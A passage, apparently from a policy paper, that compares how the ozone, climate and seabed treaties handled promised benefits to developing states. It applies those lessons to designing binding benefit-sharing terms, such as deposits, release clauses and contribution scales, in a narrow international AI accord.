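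Developing states are also bound by their commitments. In 2025 the parties to the Montreal Protocol suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs, the first time they had imposed this penalty. A state that pays could therefore expect some compliance in return.

### The same clause in the climate convention

In 1992 governments put a clause very similar to Article 5(5) of the Montreal Protocol into the UN climate convention. Under Article 4(7), the extent to which developing states carry out their commitments "will depend on" whether developed states meet theirs on finance and technology. The biodiversity convention of the same year has an almost identical provision. Neither secured reliable funding, which suggests that Article 5(5) was not the main reason the Montreal Protocol worked. Developed and developing countries are still arguing about what developed countries owe on climate.

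The IAEA's assistance fund provides a comparison from the other direction, since governments pay into it reliably without such a clause.

| | Montreal Protocol | Climate convention | IAEA assistance fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients' duties depend on finance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Procedure for using that clause | Yes | No | None needed |
| Scale of national shares | Yes | No | Yes, though voluntary |
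| Trade limits on non-members in the treaty | Yes | No | No |
| Payment record | Over nine-tenths of shares | $100 billion reached two years late | 92–99.6% of target in recent years |

A dependence clause is therefore not enough to make governments pay, and they sometimes pay without one. Article 4(7) was weak partly because developing states had few precise duties in 1992. They had to report their emissions and adopt climate programmes, but had no emissions limits to meet. If a state did less because the money was missing, the payers could not have measured what it was withholding.

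The cost of compliance may explain more. The parties noted in their London preamble, published by the Ozone Secretariat, that "the magnitude of funds necessary is predictable". CFC factories and uses were limited in number, and substitutes turned out cheaper than many people had expected. Over 35 years the Fund allocated, in total, less than a twentieth of what the climate goal promised for a single year. The climate convention also uses the idea of agreed incremental costs, but it covers power stations, farms, transport and forests, so nobody could draw up a comparable price list. Its drafters could at least have included a scale of shares, but they mentioned only the importance of "appropriate burden sharing".

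Published shares probably help the ozone fund collect its money, and may help the IAEA's fund too, but both funds also cost their donors little. No one knows whether the United States would pay 22 per cent of a $100 billion bill as readily as it pays 22 per cent of $175 million, and its record on climate finance suggests that it wouldn't.

Trade restrictions help to explain why developing states joined, and perhaps why they accepted payment for only their incremental costs. Without the restrictions, China might have demanded more than its costs. The restrictions can't explain why other states paid into the Fund, because those states had joined the treaty before the Fund existed.

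The payers' own interest better explains why they agreed to pay. In the late 1980s, US government analysts put the country's benefits from the protocol at more than a hundred times its costs, mainly because it would prevent deaths from skin cancer. American chemical companies also expected to sell the substitutes. If China had kept using CFCs, Americans would have borne some of the harm, so paying China to stop was a bargain. Climate change harms the payers too, but cutting emissions costs far more, and much of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations. Developing states could therefore threaten to do less under both treaties, but paying them to cooperate was clearly cheaper for the payers than accepting the harm only under the ozone treaty.

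### Mandatory sharing under the Law of the Sea

The deep seabed beyond national waters holds lumps of rock that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, governments declared this seabed and its minerals "the common heritage of mankind" and created an International Seabed Authority to manage them. The terms for mining companies were demanding:

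- A company had to offer the Authority two sites of equal estimated value. The Authority would keep one for developing states or for the Enterprise, an international mining company under its control.
- If the Enterprise could not buy suitable equipment and know-how on the open market, the company had to sell it the company's own on fair commercial terms. Developing states that planned to mine a reserved site could claim the same.
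- The company could choose to pay the Authority 5 per cent of the value of its metals for the first ten years of production and 12 per cent after that. On sales of $500 million a year, this came to $25 million and later $60 million. Or it could pay a lower charge plus a share of its profits.
- Member states had to finance the Enterprise's first mine. They would provide half the money as interest-free loans, divided by the UN scale, and guarantee its borrowing for the rest.

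The convention also limited seabed production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. Fifteen years after the start of commercial mining, a review conference could rewrite the system by a three-quarters vote, and the changes would bind even states that voted against them.

The United States voted against the convention, and President Reagan refused to sign it. He objected to the forced sale of technology, the production limits, amendments the United States had not approved, and too little American influence over decisions. The United Kingdom and West Germany didn't sign either. France and Japan signed but delayed ratifying. By November 1993 the convention had the 60 ratifications it needed to take effect, nearly all from developing states. Those states had a legally binding right to technology and finance, but the convention bound few of the countries that could supply either.

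Developing states had tried to use issue linkage, tying the seabed terms to the rules on passage through straits that naval powers badly wanted. The convention also covers navigation, fishing and coastal waters, and negotiators had presented it as a package that states had to accept or reject whole. But in 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would follow the navigation rules as existing customary law and expected others to respect its rights under them. This gave the United States much of what it wanted without accepting the seabed terms. It could still pursue mining from outside the convention, since Congress had passed a law in 1980 that let American companies apply for US licences to mine the international seabed, and no trade restriction kept non-parties from selling what they mined.

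### The 1994 revision

Governments renegotiated the seabed terms before the convention took effect, and in July 1994 the UN General Assembly adopted an agreement that overrides the original text wherever the two conflict. This is what happened to the main benefits:

| Term in 1982 | After the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|
| Companies must sell technology to the Enterprise on request | No longer applies; the Enterprise buys on the open market or through joint ventures, and the Authority may ask companies to help |
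| Members finance the Enterprise's first mine | No longer applies; it starts through joint ventures |
| Fixed charges of 5 and then 12 per cent, or a lower charge plus profits | Removed; the Authority sets rates comparable with mining on land |
| Production limits | Removed |
| Reserved sites | Kept |

The agreement also guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined, and gave groups of states with major interests in mining the power to block the council's decisions.

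Removing the terms brought in several states that had objected to them. Germany joined in 1994, France and Japan in 1996, and the United Kingdom in 1997. But the US Senate has never approved the convention, even though negotiators had met most of Reagan's objections. Some senators oppose giving an international body any authority over American companies, and weakening the benefit-sharing terms does not address that objection.

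Developing states may have given up less than the table suggests. Metal prices had been low through much of the 1980s, and seabed mining looked unprofitable for decades to come, so the share of profits they traded for the membership of Germany and Japan seemed to be worth little. Many developing-country governments had also become more favourable to markets by 1994. Milder seabed terms might have attracted more industrial states to the convention in 1982, but nobody can separate the effect of the terms from the change in prices and politics.

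No company has yet mined the international seabed commercially, so developing states have received no revenue from it under either version.

### The United States goes its own way

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied within days under the 1980 law. It had first gained access to the seabed through the Authority, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, and some of its sites had been reserved for developing states. Those reserved sites were the one benefit that survived 1994 almost intact, and they had gone partly to a company from a rich country that was now seeking permission from the United States instead.

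The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has since certified an exploration application from the company's American subsidiary. Conservation groups sued in September 2026, arguing that the agency had kept the relevant documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company expects NOAA to decide by mid-December on an exploration licence and a permit for commercial mining (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). In June, a second firm, Deep Sea Minerals, cleared an early step for exploring the Pacific seabed (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026).

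The first US exploration leases, awarded in November, cover federal waters, where the Authority has no role. A company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*).

Critics such as James (2026), in *A Vancouver Company's Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed*, object that the American route lets companies bypass UN protections in international waters. The US government argues that it never joined the convention and that mining is a freedom of the high seas. Many other governments regard the common-heritage principle as binding on everyone. Whoever is right in law, developing states have no dependable way to collect a share from a company that mines under a US permit. They gave up mandatory technology transfer in 1994 partly to persuade the United States to join,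 but it never did, and they didn't get the technology either.

### How much two cases can support

The ozone treaty supports writing the payment into the text when the payers need the recipients' cooperation and can tell in advance how much they will owe. Developed states kept control over that amount because the Fund's budget and spending both need their agreement. The seabed treaty suggests that a firm duty to pay is worth little if the states that would bear it lose almost nothing by refusing to join. Its terms were firmer than Article 5(5) in several ways, and it even used the UN scale to divide the cost of the Enterprise's first mine.

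The climate convention shows that a dependence clause can fail to bring in money, and the seabed convention shows the same for a scale of payment. These failures are enough to establish that neither term works by itself, but it is much harder to establish what does work. The ozone treaty had a dependence clause, a price list, a scale, trade restrictions and payers with a strong interest in the outcome, while the seabed treaty shared the scale but differed on nearly all the others. With so many differences and only two cases, several explanations fit equally well. Luck also played a part, since the ozone treaty might have ended up like climate finance if substitutes for CFCs had cost ten times as much.

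The two treaties are also extreme cases that people remember because one succeeded so well and the other had to be rewritten. A fairer test would include ordinary treaties with modest promises and mixed results. An AI accord would share features with both the ozone and seabed treaties. Frontier states would be paying to reduce a danger to themselves, as with ozone, but some of what developing states want is valuable private technology, as with the seabed.

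The ozone treaty may soon provide better evidence of how its payment clause works. If $695 million proves too little for the cuts due in 2029 and 2030, a developing state could give notice under Article 5(6) that it can't make them. The parties would then have to decide whether the payers' shortfall excuses that state from the cuts.

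## Terms that would make AI benefits binding

An AI accord could borrow any of the ozone treaty's terms and add others. Most of the useful terms either deliver part of the benefit before the supplier can change its mind or reduce what the recipient loses if the supplier defaults.

### What early delivery and release are worth

A state offered a plain promise accepts if the benefit, B, multiplied by the chance of delivery, p, is at least the cost of accepting, C. If B is 10, C is 6 and p is 0.5, the promise is worth 5. Accepting would leave the state 1 unit worse off on average, so it refuses.

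If the supplier delivers a share u of the benefit at signature, only the rest is in doubt, and the benefit is worth

uB + (1 − u)pB

With half delivered at signature, this comes to 7.5 and the deal is worth +1.5.

A release clause reduces the cost instead, by freeing the recipient from its duties if the supplier defaults. Let s now stand for the share of its cost that the recipient has already borne by then and can't recover. It bears the full cost if the supplier delivers and only the share s if not, so its expected cost is

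[p + (1 − p)s]C

If s is 0.25, the expected cost is 3.75 and the deal is worth +1.25.

| Terms | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Value of the deal | Lowest p the state accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain promise | 5 | 6 | −1 | 60% |
| Half delivered at signature | 7.5 | 6 | +1.5 | 20% |
| Release clause, s = 0.25 | 5 | 3.75 | +1.25 | 27% |
| Both terms together | 7.5 | 3.75 | +3.75 | 0% |
| Release clause, s = 1 | 5 | 6 | −1 | 60% |

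With both terms, the state would accept even if it were certain the second half would never arrive. But the release clause is worth nothing if the state can't undo any of its cost (s = 1).

### Delivery before obligation

Delivering benefits early addresses the problem that recipients have to act first. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, members have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to move their larger chip clusters into declared facilities and hand over a register of them. They must then update the register at least every 90 days. The treaty article containing these deadlines has none for delivering benefits.

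The ozone treaty gave developing states eight years of payments before their first limit took effect. That would be far too long for AI, because the computation needed for a given capability would fall about 6,500-fold in that time if it keeps falling threefold a year. The benefits would therefore have to arrive within months, which is possible for money, training places and cloud credits but not for a new data centre.

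Cloud credits are less of an advance than they seem, because the supplier delivers them year by year. If it spreads the 10 units evenly over five years and provides the first year's credits at signature, u is only 0.2 and the deal in the example just breaks even.

The supplier risks the recipient taking the early benefit and leaving. Instalments limit how much either side can lose. With five rounds, each exchanging 2 units of benefit for 1.2 units of cost, neither side can lose more than one round's worth. Instalments suit inspections, which a country can allow month by month, but not the chip register, because its first version already discloses most of what a country might want to hide.

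### Money or compute held by a third party

A supplier can also place the benefit with a third party, which releases it as long as the recipient meets its obligations and returns it to the supplier if not. This protects both sides, whereas delivery at signature protects only the recipient. A new government in the supplier state also can't stop delivery by leaving the money out of its next budget.

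Ho and colleagues mention a nuclear precedent, the IAEA's fuel bank, in their proposal for a public–private partnership to widen access to advanced AI. The bank is a stock of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan that the IAEA can sell to a member whose normal supply has failed. The buyer has to be in good standing with inspectors, but its former supplier can't block the sale.

Chips would be harder to store than uranium because, as Belfield (2025) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, new generations make them outdated within months or years. The third party would do better to hold money, since a fixed sum buys more AI capability each year. But money is useful only if someone will sell, so the supplier state would also have to grant export licences that last as long as the deposit.

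A deposit is not completely safe either, because governments can freeze funds in their territory, and a data centre in Virginia is subject to American law whoever paid for it. If half the benefit is on deposit and the recipient puts the chance of its release at 90 per cent, the deal is worth +1 instead of +1.5. Wiaterek and Snoeij want ways of sharing AI that don't rely too heavily on US or Chinese control. Holding the money in a neutral country would reduce that reliance, though most of it would still be spent on American or Chinese technology.

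### Assessed contributions

Under assessed contributions, each payer owes a set amount, so a single government can be in default, which none could be under the climate goal. The draft by Scher and colleagues already uses assessed contributions for the coalition's regular budget. The members of its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would pay on a scale they set themselves. The provision doesn't mention benefits, but extending it to cover them would take little drafting, and developing states would then know how much each supplier owes.

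If only two payers split $1 billion a year equally, though, and one stopped, half the money would be lost. By comparison, the ozone fund's largest payer owes 22 per cent. Adding Europe, Japan and the Gulf states as payers would spread the risk.

A contribution scale sets each country's share but not the total, which countries argued over in the ozone fund's latest negotiations. An AI accord could postpone that argument by writing the total for the first few years into its text. A legislature could still refuse to appropriate the money, so the scale needs a penalty for not paying, such as losing the right to vote on the budget.

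### Release when the supplier defaults

The value of a release clause depends on which duties the recipient can stop or reverse, and how soon. Suppose 2 of the 6 units of cost come from moving chips and disclosing where they are, which the recipient does at the start and can't undo. The other 4 come from inspections and forgone training runs, spread evenly over ten years.

If the supplier never delivers and the clause takes effect after one year, the recipient has borne 2.4 units, so s is 0.4 and the deal is worth +0.8. If the clause takes effect only after five years, the recipient has borne 4 units and the deal is worth zero.

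Delays like this are realistic, since official climate finance figures take more than a year to appear. An AI accord could instead release the recipient from its duties automatically, for example 90 days after an auditor reports a shortfall, unless members vote to stop it. The supplier would then have to win a vote to keep the recipient bound.

A fixed term is a weaker remedy. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends limiting AI development for a set period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for resuming it. A state could withdraw only in extraordinary circumstances. A recipient that had received none of the promised benefits could refuse to renew when the period ended. To leave earlier, it would have to argue that a missed payment was extraordinary, which would be difficult because such promises have often been broken.

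Releasing a recipient from its duties also puts little pressure on a supplier that doesn't mind losing one small member. A collective clause would add pressure, for instance by releasing all recipients if total deliveries fell below 80 per cent of the promised amount. But if those duties keep dangerous AI in check, releasing all recipients would be much more dangerous than releasing one.

### Votes for recipients

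Giving recipients a vote addresses a different failure, in which donors decide what counts as help and who receives it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council may invite other members to join its debates but not to vote. A benefit fund could have a separate committee in which suppliers and recipients have equal power, as they do on the ozone fund's committee.

China's position would need settling first. It holds one of the developing states' seats on the ozone fund's committee, but in an AI fund it would be a main supplier. If it sat with the recipients, it could help them outvote the United States on how to spend American money, which the United States would be unlikely to accept.

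Giving recipients votes over how a fund is spent doesn't oblige suppliers to pay into it, and suppliers may give less to a fund they don't control. President Reagan objected to the seabed treaty partly because it gave the United States too little control over decisions. Recipients also want different things. A country with a growing AI industry might vote for chips, and one with frequent power cuts might vote for electricity, so the largest recipients could end up directing the money to themselves.

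### Measurement by a rule fixed in advance

Climate finance showed the trouble with promising a sum before agreeing how to count it. Suppliers' compute obligations could be measured in H100-equivalents, a unit that Scher and colleagues define as the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip and use to decide which chip clusters need monitoring. A promise of 100 million H100-hours a year would take about 11,400 chips running constantly. Those chips would be worth roughly $360 million at 2025 prices.

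A supplier that promises a set number of chip-hours can't inflate its contribution by counting cloud credits at list price. Other benefits, such as data and experts' time, have no natural unit. *Unlocking AI Capacity in Low and Middle Income Countries* (2025), from the T20, the network of think tanks that advises the G20, suggests that the G20 agree on how to value all such in-kind contributions.

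Checking deliveries is easier than checking how recipients use the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that proposals for international control depend on tools that don't yet exist at the necessary standard, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. But a recipient can check whether it got the promised compute by timing a standard job. An independent auditor could repeat the test in several countries and publish the results every quarter.

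A promise of a fixed number of chip-hours soon becomes small because the industry grows so fast. An accord could instead tie the amount to new data centre construction. About 23 gigawatts of data centre capacity were under construction worldwide in September 2025, three-quarters of it in the United States, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide*. One per cent of the US portion would be about 170 megawatts.

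Suppliers could still meet such a rule in unhelpful ways, by providing hours in the middle of the recipient's night or chips with too little storage to be useful. The rule therefore needs minimum quality standards and a way to amend them that neither side controls.

### Four kinds of benefit

The terms suit some benefits much better than others.

| Benefit | Ease of counting | Can the supplier take it back? | Security risk | Dependence on private firms |
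|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Easy, in chip-hours | Yes for cloud services; harder for delivered chips | Moderate, and lower if the provider monitors use | High |
| Model access | Hard, because models and usage limits change | Yes, at once | Fairly low if the provider monitors use | Very high |
| Open weights | Easy to confirm, hard to value | No | High for dangerous models | High until release, then low |
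| Revenue shares | Easy for revenue, harder for profit | Future payments only | Low | High if firms pay directly, lower through taxes |

Access that the supplier can cut off is safer for the supplier but less credible to the recipient. For example, Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could classify customers' work to check that nobody is using shared compute to train a high-risk model. But a provider that can monitor and stop its customers' work for this purpose can also stop it for other reasons.

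Owning chips may not guarantee a country the use of them. Belfield describes "remote enforcement", in which a chip needs a regularly renewed digital certificate and slows down or stops without one. This is meant to make smuggled chips useless, but whoever issues the certificates could also disable chips that a country had lawfully bought. An accord that used this technology could have a third party issue the certificates and let it refuse them only on grounds listed in the accord.

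Model access is the hardest benefit to guarantee, because the provider can replace the model, tighten usage limits or raise the price without formally withdrawing access. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), from T7, a group of think tanks that advises the G7, calls access to AI "fragile and reversible" and recommends binding access rights and continuity clauses. A continuity clause might guarantee a volume of use, a minimum score on agreed tests and a year's notice of withdrawal. A third party could also hold a copy of the model's weights and keep the service running if the provider stopped it for political reasons. Companies would probably resist this, since each extra copy increases the risk of theft.

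Publishing a model's weights delivers it in full, so u is 1 for that model and the supplier can no longer default on it. A promise to publish the next model is as uncertain as any other promise. The security problem is that publication is irreversible. *Toward a Dual-Risk Framework for AI Governance* (Argüello, 2025) describes it as a point of no return unless enforceable international measures exist. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues instead that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is supposed to protect.

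The draft by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using models already in circulation but ban further training of them with more than 10^23 FLOP. Further training with between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP would need approval. The lower threshold is about what 16 H100s can do in a week, so a university could still adapt an older model to a local language on a small cluster.

Sharing money carries the least security risk, but the best-known scheme would pay out late, if at all. Under the Windfall Clause, which Dennis and colleagues discuss, AI companies would commit in advance to donating part of their profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. At a threshold of 1 per cent of world output, a company would owe nothing until its annual profits passed about $1.1 trillion, and no company has come close to that. A narrow accord that halted frontier development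 would make such profits even less likely.

Companies may also abandon these promises as profits get closer. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns, with any excess going to a non-profit. In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues described OpenAI's plans to drop the cap to attract investors, and the company dropped it that October. Dennis and colleagues suggest that companies are more likely to keep such a commitment if it is legally binding from the start, though a company's duty to its shareholders may limit what it can promise.

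A better option may be for governments to buy shares in AI companies and put them in a fund for developing states. The fund would own the shares from the first day, so a later government would have to confiscate them to take the benefit back. But the shares would lose value if the accord's limits hurt the companies' prospects, so recipients would bear part of that loss on top of the burden of the limits themselves.

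### Enforcement in the published designs

There is some evidence that enforcement clauses help. Scholefield and colleagues cite research by Steven Hoffman and others, who found that treaties worked better when they concerned trade or finance and had enforcement mechanisms. Governments may accept such mechanisms mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, so the finding may overstate the effect of an enforcement clause.

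The published designs for AI do contain enforcement, but most of it applies to the recipients:

- Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would refuse to export large numbers of advanced chips to any state that an international agency had not found compliant with safety standards. A state could regain access by complying. The agency would also promote benefit-sharing.
- Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI, which would share its discoveries and profits among all members. States outside the agreement, and members that broke its rules, would face export controls on chips.
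- Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would revoke violators' computing licences, make their chips shut down or restrict their trade.
- *The Open-Weight Paradox* would suspend certification after sustained non-compliance, which would limit a violator's ability to connect with approved infrastructure.
- Robert Trager and others, whose plan Scholefield and colleagues describe, would have an international body certify countries. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with the rest.

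A supplier that followed every safety rule but withheld the promised benefits would face none of these penalties. The designs have the same imbalance as the nuclear treaty.

Proposals that focus on benefits have the opposite gap. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, combines three aims: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. According to its summary, the paper proposes specific mechanisms and discusses what developing states need in order to use them, but the summary mentions no penalty for a supplier that doesn't deliver.

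Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) lists mechanisms from a workshop in Oxford, including compute credits on Indian supercomputers, shared pools of patents, and a clause in the New Delhi summit's declaration committing signatories to open-weight models. The ideas are practical, but the declaration was voluntary, so even a firmly worded clause would not have bound anyone.

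*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) recommends AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. It cites the technology transfer provisions in TRIPS as a model. Those provisions are a discouraging precedent, because few of the programmes that rich countries reported under them qualified.

Two designs might give recipients a way to enforce promises of benefits. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) suggests a mechanism for adjudicating disputes, which could hear complaints about missing benefits if the treaty made providing them a duty. A legally binding Windfall Clause would be enforceable against the company that signed it. Neither design would release a developing state from its own obligations while it waited for the benefits.

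### Dangerous capability and coercion

Binding terms make it harder for suppliers to stop sharing if it turns out to be dangerous. Dennis and colleagues warn that wider access to advanced AI could help people build weapons, and could bring in more competitors who cut back on safety testing to keep up. They think the harm could exceed the benefits.

A narrow accord would reduce some of this danger. Its limits on training would also apply to shared compute, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would require any large cluster to be in a monitored facility. A country that received 1,000 chips could use them to run existing models but not to build a frontier one. These limits wouldn't stop someone from using an existing model for cyberattacks, so providers would still need to monitor for misuse.

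Suppliers could also guarantee only the safer benefits. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with internet infrastructure and with AI applications for specific purposes such as health care and farming. This is sensible, but the Group of 77 also asks for computing power and general-purpose models. To address this difference, an accord could guarantee a sum of money that recipients could spend on any technology inspectors have cleared. If a particular model became too dangerous to share, the supplier could withdraw it but would still owe its value.

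Suppliers could also use benefits to coerce the countries that depend on them. Dennis and colleagues describe a scenario in which a frontier state restricts trade in a technology that would have spread anyway, then offers to ease the restrictions in return for concessions. Suppose a country buys 5,000 chips a year on the open market, new export controls cut this to 1,000, and an accord then provides the other 4,000. The country has accepted inspections to get the same number of chips it bought before. To prevent this, the accord could count as benefits only what recipients get beyond their purchases before the controls began.

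Coercion after the accord is signed is harder to prevent, because a supplier needs some right to cut off a country that breaks the safety rules. The accord could limit that right to breaches that inspectors have confirmed, require notice, and let a third party keep essential services such as hospital systems running during a dispute. A supplier could then cut off a country for a secret training run, but not for an unwelcome vote at the UN.

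### Which duties a default can suspend

A release clause that let a developing state host a prohibited training run after a missed payment could endanger people everywhere, including those in countries that had paid in full. Scher and colleagues believe such a run could lead to human extinction, and no supplier that agreed with them would sign the clause.

The clause should therefore suspend only secondary duties, such as membership fees and routine reports, and never the core prohibition. This limit makes the clause less valuable to the recipient but not worthless. Suppose half the recipient's cost comes from the limits on training and the checks that verify them. If these always stay in force, s can't fall below 0.5. At s = 0.5, the deal in the example is worth +0.5, and the recipient accepts if it thinks delivery is at least 43 per cent likely, compared with 60 per cent for a plain promise.

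The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, shows how two countries can separate secondary duties from the core limit. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Wasil and colleagues recount that both countries still said they would keep to the limits on warheads and delivery systems, but without inspections this was harder to confirm. Inspections are therefore a poor duty to suspend in an AI accord. Suspending the recipient's fees would be safer, as would making the defaulting supplier pay for inspections on the recipient's territory.

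The duties that are safest to suspend are often the ones the supplier values least. An agreement could instead let the recipient retaliate outside AI. WTO rules allow retaliation in a different area from the dispute, and in 2007 arbitrators decided that Antigua and Barbuda could suspend up to $21 million a year of its intellectual property obligations to the United States in a dispute over online gambling. Antigua went many years without using this right, so such a right may be of limited help to very small states.

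A deposit can make up for the lost pressure without affecting safety. In the earlier bargaining example, a frontier state had to spend 7 units to deliver the benefit. Suppose the recipient's core duties continue after a default, but it can suspend secondary duties worth 3 to the frontier state. The frontier state then gains 4 by defaulting. If it has also deposited 5 units with a third party, which pays them to the recipient on default, defaulting would save it 7 but lose it 8, so it delivers. Without secondary duties to suspend, the deposit would have to exceed 7, and the frontier state might as well pay in advance.

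## The case for leaving benefits out of a narrow accord

Each term that makes a promised benefit more reliable also gives governments something else to negotiate, pay for and check. The opposing view is that a narrow accord should promise developing states nothing, at least at first. The accord could start without most of these states, and a promise of benefits might delay its limits on AI or cause them to collapse later.

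### Who has to take part, and when

Scholefield and colleagues conclude that a safety treaty can work only if the United States and China join, and report that the campaign group PauseAI would bring in the European Union next. The United States and China have most of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers.

| States | What they control | When the accord needs them | If they refuse |
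|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier states | The leading developers and most large clusters | From the start | The accord fails |
| Chip-supply states, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Chip-making equipment, materials and memory | Before export controls begin | Outsiders can keep buying chips |
| Hosts of large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia | Chips already installed | Within days or weeks | Developers can train models there |
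| Everyone else | Small clusters and possible future sites | Over several years | Little at first, more later |

Chip-supply states matter because few other companies can do what theirs do. Belfield notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in making AI chips depend on a single company, whereas each dual-use item the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but can't join most treaties, so it would need its own arrangement.

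The accord would need a few developing states almost at once, including the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, which both belong to the Group of 77. But these two have something specific to bargain with, and the Emirates hardly need a subsidy. Separate deals with such hosts would probably cost much less than a fund for more than 130 countries.

The other developing states could join later. Scher and colleagues propose that authorities find clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days and those above 100 within 100 days. They allow two years for the smallest clusters, because most chips are in a few large facilities and small clusters take a long time to reach the limits.

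By their figures, 1,000 H100s need about 12 days to perform 10^24 operations, the draft's limit for a training run. The same cluster would need more than three years for a run of 10^26, the level above which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report. But if the operations needed for a given capability keep falling threefold a year, in a little over four years the cluster could match the result of that larger run in 12 days. A country with 1,000 chips is therefore no obstacle to a first agreement, but it could become a haven for banned training within about five years.

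Wide membership also achieves little without checks on compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention has 187 parties but no inspections. The Soviet Union belonged to it and still ran a secret biological weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff, as Wasil and colleagues recount.

### What linkage costs

Linkage has respectable support in theory. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, argued that trading concessions across issues lets governments conclude more agreements that benefit all sides. They also observed that most well-known linkage proposals aimed instead to extend a country's power on one issue to others. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, credit them and James Sebenius with pioneering work on linkage and note that both works also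 stress the added cost of negotiating.

Some of that difficulty comes from having more parties who can say no. If each party has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a text, independently of the others, the chance that all accept is about 90 per cent with two parties but only 36 per cent with 20. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use technology, decides everything by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has used its position to obstruct updates to the control lists. Other members have had to adopt controls outside the group, and they have no procedure for expelling Russia.

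An accord could pay developing states without giving them vetoes. The council of the chemical weapons organisation, for instance, decides most questions by a two-thirds majority. But governments would still have to agree on a price. In *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, Poast (2013) recalls that when US officials wanted Yemen to set up a rehabilitation programme for its citizens held at Guantánamo Bay, Yemen's president asked, "How many dollars will the US bring?" The deal failed because Yemen couldn't promise to hold the men for more than a few weeks. Poast also cites James Morrow's argument that the other side may see an offer of linkage as a sign of weakness. If frontier states offered to pay for signatures they didn't need, developing states might just ask for more.

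Including benefits could also make a treaty harder to ratify. If all 100 US senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes. Suppose 70 senators support the AI limits, but four of them would vote against a treaty that also paid for data centres abroad. A treaty with only the limits would pass, but one that included the data centres would fail with 66 votes. Congress would also have to keep approving the money in later years.

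The most serious risk is that a dispute over money could end the safety limits. McGinnis (1986), in *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, showed formally that when two parties deal with each other repeatedly on several issues, linking the issues can make cooperation rational on one where it otherwise would not be. This example uses invented numbers to show how linkage works for a frontier state and how it can go wrong. In the linked agreement, cheating on either part ends cooperation on both.

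| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Loss when cooperation ends | Does the state comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety limits alone | 3 | 8 | Yes |
| Benefits alone | 7 | 4 | No |
| Both, linked | 10 | 12 | Yes |
| Both, linked, after benefits cost 3 more | 13 | 12 | No |

A state that breaks the safety limits loses 5 more than it gains, which is more than enough to deter it. Linking the payments to the limits uses that surplus to enforce the payments too. But if the payments become too expensive, the state breaks both agreements, even though it would have kept the safety limits on their own. Suspending only secondary duties after a default avoids this, but removes much of the pressure to pay.

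Giancarlo Spagnolo's *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* finds that the effect of linkage also depends on how the issues affect each other. Linkage works best when they are substitutes, because a government that loses one can fall back on the other, so losing both at once hurts more than the two separate losses added together. When the issues are complements, each worth little without the other, linkage makes cooperation harder. It is unclear whether AI safety and benefit-sharing are substitutes or complements.

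### When linkage has helped

The most direct evidence comes from military alliances. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) uses diplomatic histories to identify alliance talks that failed, because signed treaties alone can't show whether an offer made agreement more likely. Between 1860 and 1945, offering trade cooperation raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points compared with similar talks without such an offer. Historians may have left out some offers made in failed talks, and after allowing for this, Poast puts the effect at 23 points at most.

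The offer has to be something the other side wants. Poast finds that before 1860, when many European governments were suspicious of free trade, trade offers lowered the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points, though he warns that this sample is small. He also finds that partners of states caught between two hostile rivals, which are risky allies, broke the alliance's terms less often when it included trade.

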